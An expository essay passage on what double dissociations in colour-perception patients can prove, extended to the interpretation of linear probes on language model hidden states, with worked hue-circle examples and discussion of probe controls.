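Nine patients and 20 controls saw four coloured squares at a time and clicked on the one that was a different colour. On 18 trials, three squares were identical and the fourth differed slightly. On the other 18, all four squares were visibly different shades, but three belonged to one category and the fourth to another. The researchers had chosen the displays so that healthy people would find the two kinds of trial equally difficult.

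| Kind of trial | Patients correct | Controls correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical squares, one slightly different | 92% | 97% |
| Three shades of one category, one of another | 86% | 97% |

The patients' small deficit in discrimination was not statistically significant, but their deficit in grouping was. Eight of the nine scored normally on discrimination, but four of those eight scored well below the controls on grouping. Still, a grouping score of 86% is far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they kept most of their ability to group colours.

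The patients might have done worse at grouping because they had lost the colour names. Controls could have silently named all four squares and picked the one with a different name. Rogers and colleagues therefore used a matching task that doesn't require names, in which the person saw a coloured square and chose the identical one from three options. With everything on the screen at once, patients scored 93% and controls 94%. When the square disappeared for three seconds before the options appeared, patients scored 62% and controls 76%.

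The patients had no trouble remembering pure red, green and blue, but they had difficulty with the colours in between. Nine of the ten patients in this task were impaired at the midpoint between red and green. The patients showed small signs of the same pattern even when they didn't have to remember anything. Twelve patients showed a similar division when asked to name crayons. They were almost always right about red, green, blue, yellow, black and white, but made many mistakes with brown, grey, pink and orange.

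Rogers and colleagues think that general knowledge feeds back into perception and helps keep the in-between colours stable, so those colours become harder to perceive, remember and name as the disease destroys that knowledge. They give several reasons to doubt that the loss of colour names alone could explain the results.

One of their reasons is that the patients did better than controls at pure red, green and blue, where losing names should give no advantage. That argument is weak for the memory task, because the patients scored at most about a third of a standard deviation above the controls' average on those colours. A better reason is that people who lose colour names through other kinds of brain damage don't have the same trouble with matching. RDS's success at sorting also makes it less likely that losing names is enough to disrupt grouping.

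If knowledge feeds back into perception, processing from hue to category to name is not strictly one-way, and damage at a later stage can lower scores on a matching test. Most of the patients with semantic dementia could still name a red or a blue crayon, whereas MAH cannot name even the primary colours, although his general knowledge is intact.

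## What a dissociation can and cannot prove

RDS and MAH can both tell colours apart. RDS can also largely sort the colours he cannot name, while MAH can neither sort nor name colours. Neuropsychologists often use patterns like these to infer how the mind is structured. If brain damage spares task A and impairs task B, they conclude that B depends on a process that A does not need. Tim Shallice, a neuropsychologist who used this argument himself, examined its weaknesses in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988).

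### Separate processes or a harder task

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) sets out several assumptions that the inference rests on. One is that the mind consists of components that work somewhat independently, and that everyone without brain damage has the same ones. Another is that damage can remove or weaken a component but does not add new ones or reorganise the rest. If these assumptions hold, a patient's scores come from a normal mind with a component missing or weakened, and the impaired task must need that component.

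In an early example from memory research, a man known as HM could not commit new events to long-term memory after surgery on both temporal lobes, but he could still repeat six digits. Psychologists at the time thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. HM fitted that model well, because he seemed to have lost only the extra part that long-term memory needs.

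But B may just be harder than A. Shallice imagined a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this pattern would not show that common and rare words have separate reading systems. Shallice called such a pattern a resource artefact. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare it to a damaged knee, which may let a person walk normally but not run.

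Difficulty alone cannot explain the reverse pattern, which a man known as KF showed after a head injury. He could recall only the first of two digits, but he learned pairs of words normally. If long-term memory were just the harder task, he should have failed at that too. His case also counted against the idea that everything reaches long-term memory through the short-term store.

Opposite patterns in two patients do not always show that two tasks depend on separate systems. Suppose mild damage leaves patient A with 90% on task 1 and 60% on task 2, while severe damage leaves patient B with 10% and 30%. Each patient does better on a different task, but B scores lower than A on both. A single system could produce all four scores if performance on task 1 withstands mild damage and then drops sharply, while performance on task 2 declines steadily.

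Shallice's remedy was to require that patient A score higher than patient B on task 1 and lower on task 2. More damage to a single resource cannot raise a score, so this crossover rules out the resource artefact. Other explanations remain possible, though. Shallice pointed out that two people with blind patches in different parts of the visual field also show a double dissociation, although the same kind of cell does the same job in both places.

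### Reverse cases for colour

Some of the dissociations in colour have a reverse case and some don't.

| Abilities compared | First spared, second impaired | Second spared, first impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving colours; knowing the colours of objects | IOC | Two people with achromatopsia who could still imagine colours |
| Naming seen colours; knowing the colours of objects | IOC | AA and, less clearly, RDS |
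| Matching hues; naming seen colours | Geschwind's patient | Disputed cases only |
| Matching hues; sorting colours | MAH | None among the patients described here |

IOC and another person with brain damage, PCO, could perceive and name colours but no longer knew which objects have which colours. PCO had also lost other knowledge about objects, including what they are used for. IOC still knew their shape, size and function, and was the first person on record with such a selective loss. Luzzatti and Davidoff described impaired retrieval of object colours with preserved colour naming in 1994. Stasenko, Garcea and colleagues described another person with the same pattern in *When concepts lose their color* (2014).

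Some people with cerebral achromatopsia show the opposite pattern. Shuren and colleagues (1996) and Bartolomeo and colleagues (1997) each reported someone who had lost colour perception but could still imagine colours. Preserved colour imagery is better evidence of this pattern than preserved verbal knowledge of colours would be.

Without sight, people seem to learn only a limited amount about colour from words. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) describes a study in which people blind from birth did not appear to know the usual colours of animals. Sighted people's talk is an unreliable guide to those colours. A person with achromatopsia who still knows them therefore probably learned many of them by sight before the damage.

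Together, these cases are good evidence that perceiving a colour and remembering an object's colour can fail separately. AA and IOC support a similar conclusion about naming, because AA could recall the colours of objects but named colour patches badly.

None of this shows the reverse of colour anomia, in which someone can name seen colours but cannot match them. We should not expect to find such a person if people have to perceive a hue before naming it. JPC, a former florist with achromatopsia, is a more typical case of failed colour perception. *Dependence of color on context* (D'Zmura, Knoblauch and colleagues, 1998) reports that he matched greys reliably but colours at random. His error score on the Farnsworth-Munsell test was 888, compared with 187 for RDS.

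JPC could still produce colour names, but they mostly followed brightness. When he named 175 sheets of paper against black, grey and white backgrounds, he usually called a sheet black if it was darker than its background, so on white he called 160 of the 175 black. Agreement between his names on the black and white backgrounds was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people with normal colour vision scored 0.64 and 0.79.

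Colour matching and colour naming therefore resemble the older model of memory, in which one task needs everything the other needs plus an additional stage. If that stage fails, the model predicts a single dissociation. Such a dissociation is reasonable evidence for an additional stage, provided that difficulty does not explain the result, but it does not show that matching and naming run on independent systems.

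### Four points between two scores

RDS scored 80% for sorting and 76% for name comprehension, while controls averaged 90% and 99%. The case that the stroke spared one ability and impaired the other depends on how far each score falls below the controls' average, because RDS's two scores alone would not suggest it.

John Crawford and David Howell devised a test for comparing one patient with a small control group:

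t = (x − m) / (s√((n + 1)/n))

Here x is the patient's score, m and s are the average and standard deviation of the controls' scores, and n is the number of controls. The square root allows for the error in estimating healthy people's average from a small group. With 17 controls, it is √(18/17), or about 1.029.

Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues reported t values of −15.22 for name comprehension and −2.71 for sorting. Rearranging the formula recovers the approximate spread of the controls' scores:

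- Name comprehension: s = (76 − 99) / (−15.22 × 1.029), or about 1.5 points
- Sorting: s = (80 − 90) / (−2.71 × 1.029), or about 3.6 points

RDS was therefore nearly 16 standard deviations below the controls on names and nearly three below them on sorting. (A t of −2.71 gives a p-value of about 0.015. The published 0.047 is about three times that, probably because of a correction for multiple comparisons.)

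The figure for names is inflated because controls scored close to the 100% maximum, which left their scores little room to vary. On a harder name task, a 23-point gap might amount to far fewer standard deviations. The figure for sorting is also uncertain. The 39 younger volunteers scored between 71% and 100%, which suggests a standard deviation of nearly seven points. If the matched controls had varied that much, RDS's ten-point shortfall would have given a t of only about −1.4.

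Two separate t values also don't show that RDS was worse at one task than at the other. Crawford and colleagues therefore proposed that a dissociation should require a significant difference between the patient's two scores, judged against the differences found in controls. RDS was four points worse on names than on the other task, while controls were on average nine points better on names, so his difference was 13 points from their average.

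How unusual that difference is depends on whether controls who did well on one task also did well on the other. If their two scores were unrelated, the standard deviation of the differences would be about 3.9 points, and t would be about −3.3. In the least favourable case, where the controls who did best on one task did worst on the other, t would still be −2.5. With 17 controls, a t below about −2.1 is conventionally significant. The dissociation is therefore significant in both cases, and this calculation relies much less on the tiny spread in the name scores.

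Task difficulty also can't easily explain the dissociation, because controls found sorting harder than naming and RDS did relatively better at sorting. But the task healthy people find easier is not always the one that withstands damage better. Naming might depend on a simple link between colour and word that gives perfect scores until damage reaches it and then fails abruptly, while sorting declines gradually. RDS's scores are good evidence against the usual objection that naming is simply harder, but only a crossover with another patient would rule out every version of that objection.

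MAH's results are more open to the objection that the tasks differed in difficulty. Grouping different shades may be harder than matching identical ones, and we can't check this without a sorting score for him. Rogers and colleagues avoided this problem in semantic dementia by using equally difficult displays.

### Knowledge in a damaged network

Covert effects such as MAH's seem to suggest that the brain has recognised something but cannot make the result available. Researchers have debated this interpretation mostly in prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise faces. Some people with prosopagnosia cannot say who a face belongs to, but learn its correct name faster than a wrong one. One explanation is that face recognition still works normally but has lost its connection to awareness.

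Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993) proposed in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property* that the recognition system itself is damaged but not destroyed. They built a small neural network with separate groups of units for faces, facts about people, and names. Intermediate units connected the groups, and activity could flow in both directions. Training adjusted the connection strengths until a person's face activated the right facts and name.

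The researchers then damaged the part of the network that processed faces by removing units. Naming a face requires the remaining units to settle on almost the whole correct pattern, so it suffered badly. Yet the network still showed covert recognition in three kinds of task:

- It relearned correct pairings of faces and names faster than incorrect ones.
- It settled faster when the face was familiar.
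- A face affected how quickly it could classify a name by occupation.

The relearning result is the easiest to understand. Each connection holds a little of what the network learned about many faces, so the connections that survive still partly fit the correct pairings. The damaged network therefore needs smaller changes to learn a correct pairing than a wrong one, even though it contains no intact recogniser.

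Burton, Young and colleagues got similar results from a rival network with a different kind of damage. In *Understanding covert recognition*, they simulated a patient known as PH by changing one set of connections. The units that recognise faces are intact in their model, but send too little activity to the units that identify people. This activity is below the threshold for recognising someone, but it can still speed up or interfere with responses to a related name.

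Neither explanation easily accounts for the patients' scores. *Perspectives on Prosopagnosia and models of face recognition* (Stone and Valentine, 2003) collected results from ten people with severe prosopagnosia who had to choose the familiar face from each pair. Nine scored above 50%, and the average was 55.5%, a small but statistically significant advantage over chance. The usual view had been that such people perform at chance.

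The model with the threshold should score 50%, because its decisions cannot draw on activity below the threshold. The damaged network also had difficulty, settling about as fast on unfamiliar faces as on familiar ones at levels of damage where it still showed other covert effects. In *Simulating face recognition*, Young and Burton (1999) argued more broadly that the damaged network could simulate only the data that its designers built it to explain, while their own model usually handled new tests.

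So neither model is a satisfactory account of prosopagnosia, but they show that covert effects can come from a poor representation as well as from a good one with weak connections to the rest of the system. Researchers need sensitive tests of the supposedly intact stage to decide between these possibilities. If MAH was the patient in the study of gradual colour changes, his slowness to detect them makes a poor representation more likely in his case.

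Damage to one part of the brain can also affect other parts. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, argued that undamaged parts probably do not work exactly as before, since they normally receive signals from the damaged ones. A 2025 paper makes a related claim about colour in its title, *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection with the language system*. If that is right, damage outside the visual cortex can cause a person to lose visual knowledge. A reply to Farah, *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), accepted that damage can have wider effects but denied that this requires knowledge to be spread across many units.

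### A double dissociation in one network

A crossover between two patients does not guarantee separate modules either. CAV and PW both had reading problems, but CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. These scores appear to show that the brain has one system for abstract words such as "hint" and another for concrete words such as "mug".

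Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, reproduced the opposite patterns by damaging one network in different places. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains that the network learned to turn the letters of 40 words into meanings, and those meanings into sounds. Its meaning units exchanged signals with a set of "clean-up" units, which moved a rough pattern towards the nearest meaning the network had learned.

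Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so the clean-up units helped them more. Abstract words relied more on the direct connections from the letters. Removing connections near the letters mainly harmed abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete ones. But the network used both sets of connections for every word, so neither set was a module for one kind of word.

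Bullinaria replied that the disagreement is largely about the word "module". The two places in the network did contribute unequally to the two kinds of word, which is why damaging them had opposite effects. This seems right. We can still infer from such opposite effects that two tasks depend unequally on at least two parts of a system, but Plaut's result undermines the stronger inference that each part serves only one task.

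Malharin and colleagues tried to remove even that much division of labour. Their network had only letter units and meaning units, with connections from letter units to meaning units and among the meaning units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letter units to meaning units usually harmed abstract words more than concrete words, but in some copies it did the reverse. Damage to the connections among the meaning units led only to deficits for concrete words.

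The opposite patterns in this experiment are less impressive than those of CAV and PW. Malharin and colleagues counted any copy that made larger errors on one kind of word, whether or not the difference would be unusual for an undamaged network. Random damage will push some copies slightly one way and some the other. Juola and Plunkett (2000) based their objection on this in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. The apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network were the two tails of a bell curve.

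Very small networks can exaggerate the problem because, if one unit supplies most of the signal for a particular answer, removing it works like removing a module. Bullinaria found that these accidental double dissociations disappeared when the networks had enough units to share the processing, often tens or hundreds of times the minimum needed for the task. The single dissociations remained because items that followed a regular pattern or appeared often in training withstood more damage.

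Relearning can then widen a small gap. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a model of reading, and a small difference between kinds of word became a strong dissociation as they retrained it. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues tested RDS long after his stroke, so part of the gap between his sorting and naming may reflect how he adapted to the damage.

### A stricter cut-off

A person may also have the relevant information but require unusually strong evidence before acting on it. We can use RDS's reluctance to accept colour names to calculate roughly how much of that information such caution can hide.

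Suppose that on each trial he has some amount of evidence that the name fits, and he says yes when it exceeds a cut-off. Suppose also that this evidence follows one bell curve when the name is right and another, equally wide, when it is wrong. He said yes to 42% of the correct names, so his cut-off is 0.2 standard deviations above the centre of the first curve. He said yes to 2% of the wrong names, so the same cut-off is about 2.05 standard deviations above the centre of the second. The two centres are therefore about 1.85 standard deviations apart.

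With a cut-off halfway between them, he would have been right on about 82% of trials. He was right on 70%, so his caution lowered his score by roughly 12 percentage points. The 82% estimate depends on a single mistaken yes in 50 trials. With two, it would be 78%.

Even at 82%, RDS would score well below the controls, who accepted the correct name 99% of the time. Reluctance to say yes also cannot explain his score of 76% on the two-disc name task, which forced him to choose. So he had lost much of what he knew about colour names, however reluctant he was to say yes.

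Cut-offs matter in artificial networks too. In one of Bullinaria's simulations, an output that should have been 1 counted as correct only if it was above 0.9, which requires the total signal reaching the output unit to exceed about 2.2. If damage reduces that signal from 8 to 2, the output falls to 0.88 and counts as an error, although it is still much closer to 1 than to 0.

The question a test asks can matter as much as the person's cut-off for saying yes. Stone and Valentine describe a person with prosopagnosia who saw pairs of unfamiliar faces, one of which had appeared earlier in the experiment. The person picked the earlier face about 70% of the time when asked which they preferred, but only 53% of the time when asked which they had seen before. Both tasks forced a choice between two faces, so caution about saying yes cannot explain the difference. Some trace of the earlier face affected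 the person's preference but did little to help them say which face they had seen.

### What single cases are still good for

Davies argues that neuropsychologists who move from a dissociation to separate modules are inferring the best explanation of the evidence, as other scientists do, rather than applying a special rule of logic, so a better explanation can always displace theirs. Chater is more sceptical, but his conclusion is compatible. He argues that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably reveal the structure of the mind, and that researchers need to judge each case on its merits alongside other evidence.

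On that view, networks like Plaut's add possible explanations, but evidence from patients is still informative. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) argued that lesion evidence is valuable even for networks that blur the boundaries between modules, and built two such models of parts of the spelling process. A good model has to reproduce the details of a patient's errors as well as the overall scores, and this requirement can rule out many competing models.

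It makes sense to study patients one at a time because averaging their scores is only valid if they have the same damage. If RDS and MAH were grouped together as people who cannot name colours, their average sorting score might suggest a moderate difficulty that neither of them has. It would also hide the main reason for thinking that naming and sorting can dissociate.

The weakness is in how researchers find such people. In *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021) recruited 64 people by the location of their stroke rather than by unusual symptoms. All had had a stroke in the posterior cerebral artery, which also supplies the region damaged in RDS. Most had trouble with words, objects and faces alike, or with none of them. Only a minority had a selective deficit, and it was always worst for words.

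Anyone who searches through enough patients will find some striking patterns by chance, as Juola and Plunkett did in their network. This makes small differences hard to trust, but RDS's difficulty with colour names is much too large to dismiss as chance. It also appeared in several tasks, and there was evidence that he was not sorting colours by silently naming them. However, his condition is rare, which limits what we can learn from him about most strokes.

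### Systems with no damage

An undamaged language model can give a wrong answer when a probe could recover the right one, so the usual reasoning about patients applies to it only loosely. A patient's failure is informative partly because we know roughly what the person could do before the brain damage, and what other people's brains do. A trained model may never have been able to express the answer, so there may be no missing part to identify.

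Developmental conditions raise the same problem. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Commentary on Thomas*, agree that the standard logic should not be applied uncritically to people whose difficulties arose during development, and they would extend the warning to every other disorder. A child's brain develops around an early weakness. Later stages may learn from poor input or miss experience they need, so the adult does not have a normal mind with one component removed.

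Learning can also separate functions without any damage. In *Modeling Integration and Dissociation in Brain and Cognitive Development*, O'Reilly describes how brain areas can become more specialised or more integrated during development. In his account, different kinds of learning make conflicting demands on a network, and specialised areas help to meet them. A gap between two of a model's abilities might similarly come from what its training rewarded.

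MAH is therefore a closer comparison than RDS for a model that has never answered correctly. MAH and the model may both have information that they never learned to use for a particular task. MAH may never have formed a full set of colour categories, and training may never have connected the information a probe finds to the model's answer. The comparison is still loose, because MAH can be compared with people who developed normally, while there is no standard undamaged version of a language model.

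RDS is a better comparison if an earlier version of the model answered correctly. Suppose further training makes the model give wrong answers, while a probe still finds the right ones in its hidden states. Researchers could then say that the model had lost an ability, as they can with a stroke patient, and compare it with its earlier version. They would still have to check that the further training had left the rest of the model mostly unchanged, because training can change every connection at once.

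## How a linear probe differs from a matching test

In a hue-matching test, the examiner shows MAH two patches, and he uses whatever his visual system has computed about them to give an answer. A linear probe doesn't require the language model to answer anything. The researcher trains the probe on the model's hidden states, supplying the correct answers, and then reads off the probe's predictions. The correct answers may rest on a distinction that the model has never had to make.

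A matching test and a linear probe differ in who performs the readout, the step from an internal state to an answer. If MAH matches two colour patches correctly, he must have been able to use information about their hue. A correct prediction from a probe shows that the researcher can use the information, but the model may not be able to. The closest equivalent in human research is therefore a classifier trained on brain scans.

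### Colour signals that a person cannot see

When two colours of equal brightness alternate 25 or more times a second, people see one steady colour. Jiang, Zhou and He (2007), in *Human visual cortex responds to invisible chromatic flicker*, scanned people's brains while they looked at this flicker and at a matching steady display. Activity differed between the two displays in many visual areas, but not in VO, a colour region on the underside of the brain.

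In a matching test, these people would presumably call the two displays the same, although anyone with the scans could tell them apart. People cannot report the signal or use it to match, but it still has some effect, because invisible flicker causes adaptation, a change in how they respond to flicker afterwards.

When a classifier can decode information from brain activity, neuroscientists often infer that the brain represents that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. The best argument for the dictum is that a linear classifier only computes a weighted sum, which a single neuron could also compute, so the brain should be able to read out anything the classifier can.

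They reply that a classifier will use any difference between two sets of recordings, whether or not the brain uses it. In one experiment, classifiers identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but with only 65% accuracy from V5, which specialises in motion. The classifiers probably relied on a bias in how V1's responses are laid out, from which we can learn little about how the brain works out motion.

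The argument from weighted sums is stronger for language models than for brain scans. A probe reads the exact numbers that the model passes to its next layer, whereas a scanner measures blood flow. The next layer also computes weighted sums of those numbers, so it could compute the same sum as the probe, but training may have given it quite different weights.

Ritchie and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people in a scanner judged the shapes of objects. In the lateral occipital cortex, which helps to recognise objects, a classifier could recover the shape's category on trials that people got right but not on those they got wrong. Earlier visual areas showed no such difference, so the right answer was apparently still present in those areas when people gave the wrong one. Similarly, a probe may find the right answer in a model's hidden states when the model answers wrongly.

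### Twelve hues on a circle

Suppose a simple system only registers hue. It places 12 hues at 30-degree steps around a circle, and its hidden state for the hue at angle θ is h = (cos θ, sin θ). A researcher labels the hues at 90, 120 and 150 degrees green and fits a probe with weights w = (−0.5, 0.866). These weights point towards 120 degrees, so w·h equals cos(θ − 120°). This is 1 at 120 degrees, 0.866 at 90 and 150 degrees, and 0.5 or less for the other nine hues. With a cut-off of 0.707, the probe classifies all 12 hues correctly.

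The researcher then invents a category that covers 30, 60 and 90 degrees. A probe with weights (0.5, 0.866) and the same cut-off again classifies every hue correctly. All neighbouring hues are equally far apart, so nothing in the system favours green over the invented category. The probes show that hue is present in a form that a weighted sum can use, but they don't show that the system groups hues in either way.

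Testing the probe on a hue left out of its training would not help. If the researcher leaves out 120 degrees, any probe that accepts 90 and 150 but rejects 60 and 180 must also accept 120, because a straight line can cut only one arc from a circle. The same is true of 60 degrees in the invented category.

If this system could compare two of its own states, it would pass a hue-matching test. It would have no basis for sorting colours, so its results would look like MAH's, even though a probe for green would score 100%. A perfect probe score for a category is therefore compatible with either colour agnosia or colour anomia.

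*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* gives a similar example, a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. One form can be worked out from the other, so decoding succeeds even when the system uses only one of them.

### Random labels and probe capacity

A linear probe can pick out a category of three hues only if they are next to each other on the circle. Of the 220 ways to choose three hues out of 12, just 12 meet this condition, so the probe fails for about 95% of random choices. If the category consists of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, for example, the best linear probe accepts one of the three and rejects everything else, which classifies 10 of the 12 hues correctly.

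A perfect score can show less when the hidden state has more numbers. Suppose it has 12, one for each hue, and the number for the current hue is 1 while the rest are 0. A linear probe can then pick out any category by giving the chosen hues a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, with a cut-off of 0.5, so a perfect score shows only that the system can tell the hues apart.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which they gave every distinct word a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. Since these tags have no grammatical pattern, the probe has to memorise the tag for each word, which it can then apply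 when the word appears in new sentences.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. It falls when the probe has high capacity, meaning roughly that it could learn many different labellings.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
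| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. The linear probe fits random tags much better than it fits random categories on the circle, because ELMo's hidden states have many more than two numbers. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 92.3% with real labels and 93.0% with random ones.

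Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise.

Their method assumes that success on random tags comes only from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its own prompt-based probe scored 74% on random tags and looked unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A probe can memorise a tag for "cat" only if the hidden state still shows that the word is "cat". Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on both the hidden states and the probe's capacity.

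Selectivity would not expose the invented colour category either, because green and the invented category both have a selectivity of 17 percentage points compared with the random set at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is true of the circle if "encodes" means that the property can be worked out from hue, but it doesn't follow that the system has a category for that property.

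### Information that depends on the observer

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, took a different approach. Instead of correcting a probe's score for its capacity, they made the observer's limits part of the definition of information. The usable information that a state Z gives about a label Y is

I(Z → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here H(Y | Z) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor of a chosen kind can reach when given Z, and H(Y) is the lowest without Z. Surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the predictor assigned to the right answer. In ordinary information theory, the observer can use any predictor.

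Three of the 12 hues on the hue circle are green. Without h, the best prediction always gives green a probability of 25%, which has an average surprise of 0.81 bits. A linear probe given h can bring the average surprise arbitrarily close to zero, so h holds 0.81 bits of usable information about whether a hue is green.

For the set at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the usable information is exactly zero, because the three directions cancel out and no choice of weights gives better probabilities than a constant 25%. A hard cut-off still classifies 10 hues correctly, but that count doesn't reflect how wrong the probabilities are. An observer with unlimited computing power would obtain the full 0.81 bits.

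Computation can therefore create usable information, although it cannot create ordinary information. Suppose a later layer adds a third number to the state, 4x³ − 3x, where x is cos θ. This equals cos 3θ, which is 1 for the three chosen hues and 0 or −1 for the rest. A linear probe now gets the full 0.81 bits, even though the later layer has received no new information about the hue. Ritchie and colleagues quote a neuroscientist who makes the same point about vision: the retina already holds everything the visual system can act on, but not in a form that later neurons can easily use.

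*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the theory to comparisons between networks and notes that usable information is directional. A weighted sum may easily predict one state from another, but not the other way round.

A test of what information the model itself can use would have to rely only on the model's own remaining layers, with their trained weights, to extract it.

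The theory also explains why a failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent. Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. All the networks did this perfectly, but linear probes on some of them had trouble recovering the numbers at certain positions. Those networks must have kept the information, since their answers were right, but in a form that a weighted sum could not fully recover.

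### Controls in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now routinely use random labels, though not always as Hewitt and Liang did. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 language models to sort the evidence given to a model into three classes. Accuracy was between 69% and 91% with real labels and averaged 33% with shuffled ones, which is what guessing would give.

This gap is weak evidence about a probe's capacity. When each example gets its own random label, nothing the probe memorises will help with new examples, so even a probe of enormous capacity should score at chance. The control can reveal a fault in the fitting procedure or a score inflated by unequal class sizes, but to test capacity, the random labels have to be attached to something that recurs in the test set, such as a word.

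*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when the researcher copies them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The first control therefore deliberately uses position as the recurring feature. It gives every position its own random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting where a state came from. The second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this second control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had detected more than position.

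The probes in *Excess Separability* (2026) look for signs that a model has seen a set of test questions during training. If the seen and unseen questions differ in style, a probe could separate them on style alone, so the paper also requires a comparison with the best classifier that anyone can build from such surface differences. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly compares its probes with classifiers that use only features of the wording, and it leaves whole types of scenario out of training.

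Researchers can also repeat the analysis on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that predicted the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran.

A comparable test in the paper used BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of its trained ones, and 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe on the hidden states could still predict, better than chance, whether a review was positive. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so the hidden states still carry information about words such as "awful". In the paper's tests, comparing probes on trained networks with probes on random ones removed some apparent findings and made others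 much smaller.

This control would expose the problem with the hue circle. If random weights stretch and rotate the circle into an ellipse, a straight line can still cut off any run of neighbouring hues. Probes for green and for the invented category would both score 100% on the random network, so their success would be no reason to think that training had taught the system either category.

When a linear probe does poorly, a more flexible probe can test whether the information is there in a more complicated form. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tried this with a probe that had a hidden layer, which generally did slightly worse than the linear one. In one network it scored 0.525, against the linear probe's 0.560, so the restriction to weighted sums was probably not why the linear probe did poorly. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies Hewitt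 and Liang's subtraction to a measure of how strongly training acts on a concept.

These controls make it harder to mistake a feature of the probe, the wording or the network's architecture for something the model has learned, but a researcher still does the readout in all of them.

### Letting the model do the matching

A test closer to hue matching would put two items in a prompt and ask the model whether they are the same in some respect, so that the model has to compare them itself. The model that Villuri and colleagues studied, which says YES to every argument, could be given two arguments and asked whether they are alike, meaning that both conclusions follow or neither does.

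A model that favours YES may also answer YES to this question. Odd-one-out questions avoid the problem. The prompt could contain four numbered arguments, three valid and one invalid or the reverse, and the model would reply with the number of the odd one out. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Since a model may also favour a particular number, each argument should appear in every position.

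The test items need to be chosen as carefully as the coloured discs that RDS sorted. For instance, a text-only model can match the colour codes #FF0000 and #FE0000 without any information about hue, because their characters are nearly the same. In a categorisation test, the two items that belong together should therefore look less alike than items that don't belong together.

The model could also answer by silently naming each item and comparing the names. A researcher can check for this by testing whether success at sorting correlates with success at naming, as Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues did with RDS. It is also best to require an immediate answer, because a model that writes out its reasoning can name every item before comparing them.

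Success on a matching test would be much better evidence than a successful probe that the model can use the information, at least for comparing items. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model has to keep track of several items and compare them, whereas a probe is applied to one hidden state at a time. As with MAH's sorting, the model may also have misunderstood the question.

### Comparing distances without fitting a probe

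Researchers can also look for categories in the hidden states without training a classifier. In the simplest method that Ritchie and colleagues describe, they split the recordings in half and check whether patterns from the same condition resemble each other more than patterns from different conditions do. This method fits no weights to the labels, so probe capacity is not a concern.

In *Temporal sensitivity for achromatic and chromatic flicker across the visual cortex*, Patterson Gentile, Spitschan and colleagues (2024) used this method on scans of three people who watched lights flicker at up to 64 times a second. The fastest flicker in brightness produced almost no overall response in V1, but the pattern of activity there still showed a subtle trace of it. Comparing patterns can therefore be quite sensitive, but the researcher is the one reading the pattern, and the trace may be of no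 use to the person.

Comparing distances within a category to distances across its boundary is a misleading test for categories, because neighbouring hues are close together whether or not they form one. On the hue circle, two greens are on average 0.68 apart, while a green and a hue outside the category are 1.54 apart. The invented category gives exactly the same figures, as would any other run of neighbouring hues of the same length.

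A fair test compares pairs that differ equally in hue. The hues at 90 and 120 degrees are both green, while those at 60 and 90 degrees lie on either side of the boundary. The hues in each pair are 30 degrees apart and have a distance of 0.52, so the circle contains no green category.

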